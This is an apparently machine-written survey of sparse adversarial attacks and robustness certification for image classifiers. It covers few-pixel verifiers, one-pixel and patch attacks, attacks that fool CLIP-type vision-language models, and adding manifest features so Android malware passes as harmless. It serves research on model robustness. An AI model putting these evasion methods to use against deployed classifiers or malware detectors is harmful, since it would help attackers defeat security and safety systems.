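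Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, prove that this sum gives the same answer as the smallest convex set containing all the permitted images. A simpler shape, similar to an L1 budget, has almost the same volume when the image has many pixels, but it lets the attacker use the whole budget on the most damaging pixel. In the example, that would lower the function by 2 × 5 = 10, and the proof would fail.

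If the linear function falls below zero, the model may still be safe, because the true margin could be much higher. The verifier then divides the problem into smaller ones. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels, too many to check separately, so verifiers check larger groups of pixels that each contain many of these sets. For example, seven pixels form 21 pairs, but seven well-chosen groups of three contain every pair. If the model is safe however the pixels in a group change, it is safe for every pair in that group.

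CoVerD, the verifier in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), lets the groups differ in size. For five changed pixels, it needs roughly a tenth as many groups as its predecessor, Calzone, at a similar average group size. When a group fails, CoVerD splits it further. Once only k pixels remain, it passes the problem to an exact optimisation program. The tighter bound from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

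*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds another way to divide the problem. Its verifier can fix one changed pixel and let the other four be anywhere. If the bound proves the model safe in that case, the proof covers all 15.5 billion five-pixel sets that include the fixed pixel. If not, the verifier fixes a second pixel and tries again. On each image, FocusBranch samples both ways of dividing the problem and picks the plan that looks fastest.

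The evaluation of FocusBranch covered 13 networks and ran on four H100 GPUs, with a limit of 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. Images with a known adversarial example, mostly found by the gradient attack σ-zero, were excluded beforehand. FocusBranch proved the model safe on 99.8% of the remaining cases at three pixels, 98.8% at four, 86.6% at five and 57% at six. At five pixels, it settled 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for the improved CoVerD.

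The table shows results for six of the networks. Each test used 100 images, except those for the last two networks, which used ten. The times are averages over successful proofs only.

| Network | Neurons | Pixels changed | Correct before attack | No known adversarial example | Proved safe | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for sparse changes | 384 | 6 | 99 | 61 | 49 | 54 s |
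| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 3 | 99 | 91 | 91 | 5 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 5 | 99 | 68 | 47 | 192 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 6 | 99 | 59 | 13 | 401 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 6 | 94 | 62 | 55 | 131 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 4,504 | 6 | 86 | 47 | 4 | 602 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 34,688 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 793 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 302 s |

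Robust accuracy lies between the number of images proved safe and the number with no known adversarial example. For the fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 neurons, the two numbers are equal when up to three pixels can change, so its robust accuracy on the 100 images tested is exactly 91%. At six pixels, 46 images remain unresolved, so robust accuracy could be between 13% and 59%. An evaluator with only the attack result would report 59%.

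The gap depends on the network as well as the pixel budget. At six pixels, it is seven points for the convolutional MNIST network with 3,604 neurons and 43 points for the Fashion-MNIST network. A failed attack at the same pixel budget is therefore close to a proof of robustness for some models and weak evidence for others.

Exact verification still handles much smaller problems than the main attack tests. Those tests allowed 20 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. Deng and colleagues' verification on CIFAR-10 allowed only three, and it covered four images and a small network. Three colour pixels contain nine values, which already makes the linear bounds loose. The largest network in the study has fewer than 35,000 neurons, and its proofs for three greyscale pixels took about 13 minutes per image.

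A software mistake can also make a certificate wrong. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a widely used verification library, reported some images as safe although other tools had found adversarial examples for them within the budget. The mathematics was sound, but the code was written for input values between 0 and 1, and some of the networks used a different scale. Running an attack on certified images is an easy way to catch such errors, since one success disproves a certificate that is meant to hold with certainty.

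## Do sparse tests carry over to larger models and other kinds of data?

One pixel is 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.002% of a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, so the same pixel budget covers a share about 49 times smaller on ImageNet. Changing the same share of pixels doesn't make the tests equivalent either. Fifty pixels are about 0.1% of an ImageNet photograph, and with that budget Sparse-RS fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 94.6% of photographs, while the one-pixel attack succeeded on only about 30% of CIFAR-10 images. The two results come from different attacks and networks, but an attacker with fifty pixels also has more freedom, because it can choose a separate position and colour for each one.

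### Resizing, compression and filtering

Croce and colleagues attacked photographs that were already at the network's input size. Real photographs are usually larger, and the system around the model shrinks them first. Suppose it reduces an 896 by 896 photograph to 224 by 224 by averaging each 4 by 4 block. Flipping one original pixel from black to white then shifts one pixel of the smaller image by 1/16 of the full range, or about 16/255. The attacker has to change all 16 pixels in a block to get a full flip, so changing 50 pixels at the network's input size takes 800 changes in the original, which is about 0.1% of the pixels in both cases.

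Some resizing methods keep one pixel from each block of 16 and discard the others, so only changes to the kept pixels carry over, and they do so in full. An attacker who knows the method can target those pixels. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes a label-only attack that takes the scaling step into account, and reports that most defences built into that step are ineffective against it.

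Compression tends to work better against faint changes than strong ones. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that JPEG compression often restored the correct answer after a small FGSM change, but not after a larger one. Sparse attacks that flip pixels make very large changes to those pixels. *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that a compression method that smooths out fine detail did little to remove sparse changes, and cites two studies that found median filters much more effective.

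A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If a white pixel is surrounded by eight grey ones with values between 0.48 and 0.52, the middle of the nine values is still about 0.5, so the filter turns the white pixel grey. The attacker has to whiten at least five of the nine pixels to make the centre white after filtering. The filter can therefore erase scattered pixels but leave a small solid block intact.

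An attack that queries the whole system can adapt to the filtering. Sparse-RS would receive the scores after filtering and keep only the swaps that still lower the margin. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) notes that stronger or adaptive attacks have beaten most defences of this kind.

However, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that adding a single processing step made label-only attacks up to seven times less effective. The steps they consider include cropping, resizing, rounding and JPEG compression. These steps turn many different inputs into the same image, so an attack that ignores them wastes queries on changes that have no effect. They also report that an attacker who knows the step can do much better. None of these attacks was sparse, so the factor of seven may not hold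 for SparseEvo or Pointwise.

### What the one-pixel studies cover

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies from 2017 to early 2026. Most of them rely on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or simple synthetic images, and the review rates the data as highly diverse in only four. Tissue slides, chest X-rays, traffic signs, faces and satellite images each receive little coverage. Nearly all the networks tested are convolutional, and the review found almost no standardised tests on vision transformers or on the image encoders of multimodal models.

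Part of that gap may come from the search, which required the phrase "one-pixel attack" or "single-pixel attack". It could easily have missed papers that call their method "sparse", and it may have missed SparseEvo's tests on a transformer for that reason.

Most of the studies report a success rate, but only a few report the number of queries or the running time. They also use different datasets, networks and goals, and Morshed and colleagues warn that their success rates therefore can't be used to rank the attacks.

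Some of the review's figures need the same caution. It gives success rates of up to 68% on CIFAR-10 and around 16% on ImageNet, and attributes the drop to larger and richer images. But the 68% is Su and colleagues' result for Kaggle's altered images, not the original test set, and their ImageNet search was short for images of that size. The effect of resolution is therefore probably much smaller than the review suggests. The review also reports that JPEG compression cut attack success to 12.5%, but it links that figure to FGSM in one passage and to attacks in general in a table, so the figure can't be used as evidence about single-pixel attacks.

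### Vision-language models

CLIP and similar models learn from pairs of images and captions, and score how well a caption fits an image. To use one as a classifier, an evaluator writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption scores highest. The model therefore gives one score per class, which is all a score-based sparse attack needs from it.

Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, ran an early black-box test on four of these models and two ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They used differential evolution to change 4, 9 or 16 pixels, with up to 30,000 queries per image. In some attacks the pixels could be scattered, and in others they had to form a row, column, diagonal or square. They tested each model on 100 photographs that it had classified correctly. They changed the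 pixels after resizing the images, so resizing could not weaken the changes.

With 16 scattered pixels, or 0.03% of the image, the attack pushed CLIP to a chosen wrong class on 68% of images. No targeted attack exceeded 45% on a ResNet-50 or 25% on VAN-base, another ImageNet classifier. Botocan and colleagues suspect that CLIP and the other multimodal models are weaker because they were never trained on a fixed list of classes. Lower accuracy could also contribute. CLIP classified only 56% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 81% for the ResNet-50, and may have had smaller margins even on the images it got right. But accuracy can't explain everything, because GroupViT was the least accurate model, at 32%, and the researchers still rank it as more robust than CLIP.

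ALIGN, the only one of the four with a convolutional image encoder, did worst. Changing a 4 by 4 block of pixels made it misclassify 99% of images, and even randomly generated blocks succeeded on 85%. Botocan and colleagues argue that a solid block corrupts the entire input to a small convolutional filter. But the ResNet-50 and VAN-base are also convolutional, and scattered pixels worked better than blocks on both.

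The ALIGN result also shows that the search for scattered pixels was weak. A scattered attack can change any 16 pixels, including 16 that form a square, so the best scattered attack is at least as good as the best block attack. If the block attack succeeded more often, the scattered attack must have missed adversarial examples. The scattered attack had 80 numbers to set, compared with 50 for the block attack.

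*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to change only the pixels on two crossing lines, about 1% of a 384 by 384 image (1,532 pixels). These pixels are fixed in advance, so the attack avoids the hardest part of an ordinary sparse attack, which is choosing the pixels. It only sets their 4,596 colour values, each within a cap (a quarter of the full range in the paper's tests of individual settings). The set of allowed changes is therefore a convex box, as it is for PGD under an L-infinity budget.

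The attacker uses gradients from their own CLIP-type model to move the image's internal representation away from true descriptions and towards false ones. On 300 photographs of everyday objects, the accuracy of four CLIP-type classifiers fell from 93–98% to 30–64%. Hu and colleagues then gave altered images to six models that write captions and answer questions, without adapting the changes to those models. The table gives the percentage scores GPT-4 assigned to the models' output.

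| Model | Captions, before | Captions, after | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 46.4 | 68.0 | 47.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 44.2 | 64.0 | 48.9 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 11.6 | 45.0 | 14.3 |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-L version) | 75.1 | 21.9 | 63.0 | 18.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 75.0 | 59.0 | 54.0 | 19.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 40.9 | 68.0 | 44.7 |

The attack clearly transfers, but all six models process images through CLIP-type encoders, so they are closely related to the model that supplied the gradients. It is unknown how well the attack would transfer to an unrelated system. Hu and colleagues compared it with attacks that alter lighting and shadows, which shows little about how well a black-box search would do with the same pixels.

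The attack's success rate also depends on the choice of classes. Across the four classifiers, the attack caused errors on an average of 51% of the everyday photographs, which have 80 possible classes, and 95% of ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000. Many ImageNet classes are closely related, such as similar breeds of dog, so a slight shift in the representation may be enough to change the label. A high success rate on ImageNet therefore doesn't mean that the model can no longer recognise the general content of the picture.

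The newest of the six models, LLaVA-1.6, dates from early 2024. Botocan and colleagues deferred testing Gemini and other text-generating models to future work, so neither study tests a current commercial system. A black-box sparse test of a chat model would also need a new measure of progress, because a written answer comes with no class scores from which to compute a margin.

### Patches, frames and strokes

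Several sparse attacks restrict the shape of the change as well as its size, because a sticker, a scratch or a splash of mud covers a connected area, unlike a dead element in a camera sensor, which affects a single pixel. The table compares three black-box attacks on ImageNet. Each has 10,000 queries, and any wrong label counts as success. The stroke results come from a different group, which may have used different versions of the networks.

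| Change | Pixels | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels (Sparse-RS) | 50 | 97.6% | 94.6% |
| One 20 by 20 patch (Patch-RS) | 400 | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| Thin strokes (STROKE) | about 500 on average | 100% | 92.8% |

Patch-RS, the patch version of Sparse-RS, tries four changes to the patch's colours, then one to its position, and keeps any that lower the margin. Its patch covers eight times as many pixels as the scattered attack changes, but it fools the model on fewer images. Some of the gap comes from the search, since a gradient attack with the same size of patch had a 98.3% success rate on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, however, that gradient attack reached only 82.2%, well below the rate for 50 scattered pixels. A model can therefore fail a scattered-pixel test on nearly every image and still withstand many patches.

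A real sticker also has to work on more than one image. Croce and colleagues made universal patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, and pasted them at random positions on photographs that the attack had not used. The Patch-RS patches made VGG-16 predict the chosen class 71% of the time. They also tested frames, which are borders around the image where the attack chooses only the colours. They report very high success rates with a frame two pixels wide, which covers 3.5% of the image.

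*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) attacks images by drawing thin coloured rectangles that look like scratches or pen marks. In most of the untargeted tests, each stroke is 24 pixels long and one or two wide. The attack tries 25 random strokes, keeps the one that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct class, and repeats until the strokes cover a set share of the image. It then removes one stroke at a time and tries 25 replacements, keeping a replacement only if it improves the attack. With slightly shorter strokes covering at most 1% of the image, this second stage raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 84.6%.

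That limit applies to the average over a batch of images, and the attack stops adding strokes to an image once the model misclassifies it. If half of a batch is misclassified with 0.5% of the area covered, coverage in the other half can reach 3.5% before the average reaches 2%. Strokes may therefore cover much more than the stated area on the images that are hardest to attack, which gives STROKE an advantage over Patch-RS, whose patch has a fixed size.

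Even so, adversarial training against small changes gave no visible protection against STROKE at the 2% setting. The attack succeeded on every image against a ResNet-50 trained for L-infinity changes of 4/255, and it needed an average of 243 queries, compared with 796 on the ordinary ResNet-50. PatchGuard, a defence that limits how much any one area of the image can influence the model's prediction, reduced the success rate to 55.2%.

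Gupta and colleagues also photographed altered images with a phone, from 20 centimetres away with no tilt. The success rate fell from 99% to 46%. For IMPACT, an attack that builds irregular patches, it fell from 85% to 52%. Thicker shapes may survive being photographed better than thin strokes, but one distance and one angle are not enough to establish this. The test also gives no error rate for photographs of unaltered images, so the camera alone could have caused some of the errors.

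Patches and strokes match the shape of physical damage much better than scattered pixels do. They still overstate the danger from accidents such as mud splashes, because the attack selects the most harmful position and colour instead of leaving them to chance.

### Malware: features that are either present or absent

For some kinds of data, attackers really are limited in how many changes they can make. Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on Drebin, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. The dataset describes each app with 545,333 yes-or-no features. Their neural network classified 98.85% of test apps correctly and missed 4.29% of the malicious ones.

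The attacker wants a malicious app to pass as harmless and still work. Removing a feature could break the app, so the attack may only add features. These must come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and the permissions it requests. An unused permission, for example, doesn't stop the app from working. This leaves at most 233,727 features that the attack can switch on. Sparse-RS needs only a small adjustment. It no longer chooses colours, since every change is from 0 to 1, and it swaps features in and out of the set the same way it swaps pixels.

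An L-infinity budget can't usefully limit an attack on an app's binary features. Each feature is either present or absent, so any epsilon below 1 forbids every change, while an epsilon of 1 lets the attacker switch on all 233,727 features at once. An L0 budget can limit the attacker to any number of changes. Croce and colleagues allowed their attack, Sparse-RS, 80 or 160 added features and 10,000 queries, and report very high success rates at both budgets. Its lead over attacks that estimate gradients was largest when queries were few. Sparse-RS edits the row of features rather than the app, so the result assumes that a programmer could make the same additions without breaking the app.

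### Text: counting edits

Computers store text as code numbers, and the distance between two codes does not measure how similar the characters are in appearance or meaning. The Latin letter "a" has the code 97 and "b" has 98, so raising every code by 1 is a tiny L-infinity change, but it turns "bad" into "cbe". The Cyrillic letter that looks the same as "a" has the code 1072, so replacing one with the other is a large L-infinity change that most readers would not see.

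Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, note that an attack on text can alter either the tokens or the embeddings. An L-infinity budget makes sense for embeddings, but a slightly shifted embedding usually corresponds to no real token, so someone who can only type text into a service can't submit it.

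For text, the natural limit is the number of edited characters or words, but a plain L0 count needs adjusting so that an insertion counts as a single edit. Adding one invisible character at the start of a message shifts every later character by one place, so the two versions would differ at almost every position.

Boucher and colleagues studied changes of this kind, including invisible and lookalike characters. According to the survey *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022), they found weaknesses in text systems from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM, and concluded that such systems need to clean their input thoroughly.

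Changing a word counts as adversarial only if the sentence keeps its meaning, because a single word can alter the correct answer. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good", for example, makes "positive" the correct label. Someone therefore has to check the meaning of each altered sentence. Replacing a letter with a lookalike doesn't change the meaning, so it needs no such check and is closer to changing a pixel than replacing a word is.
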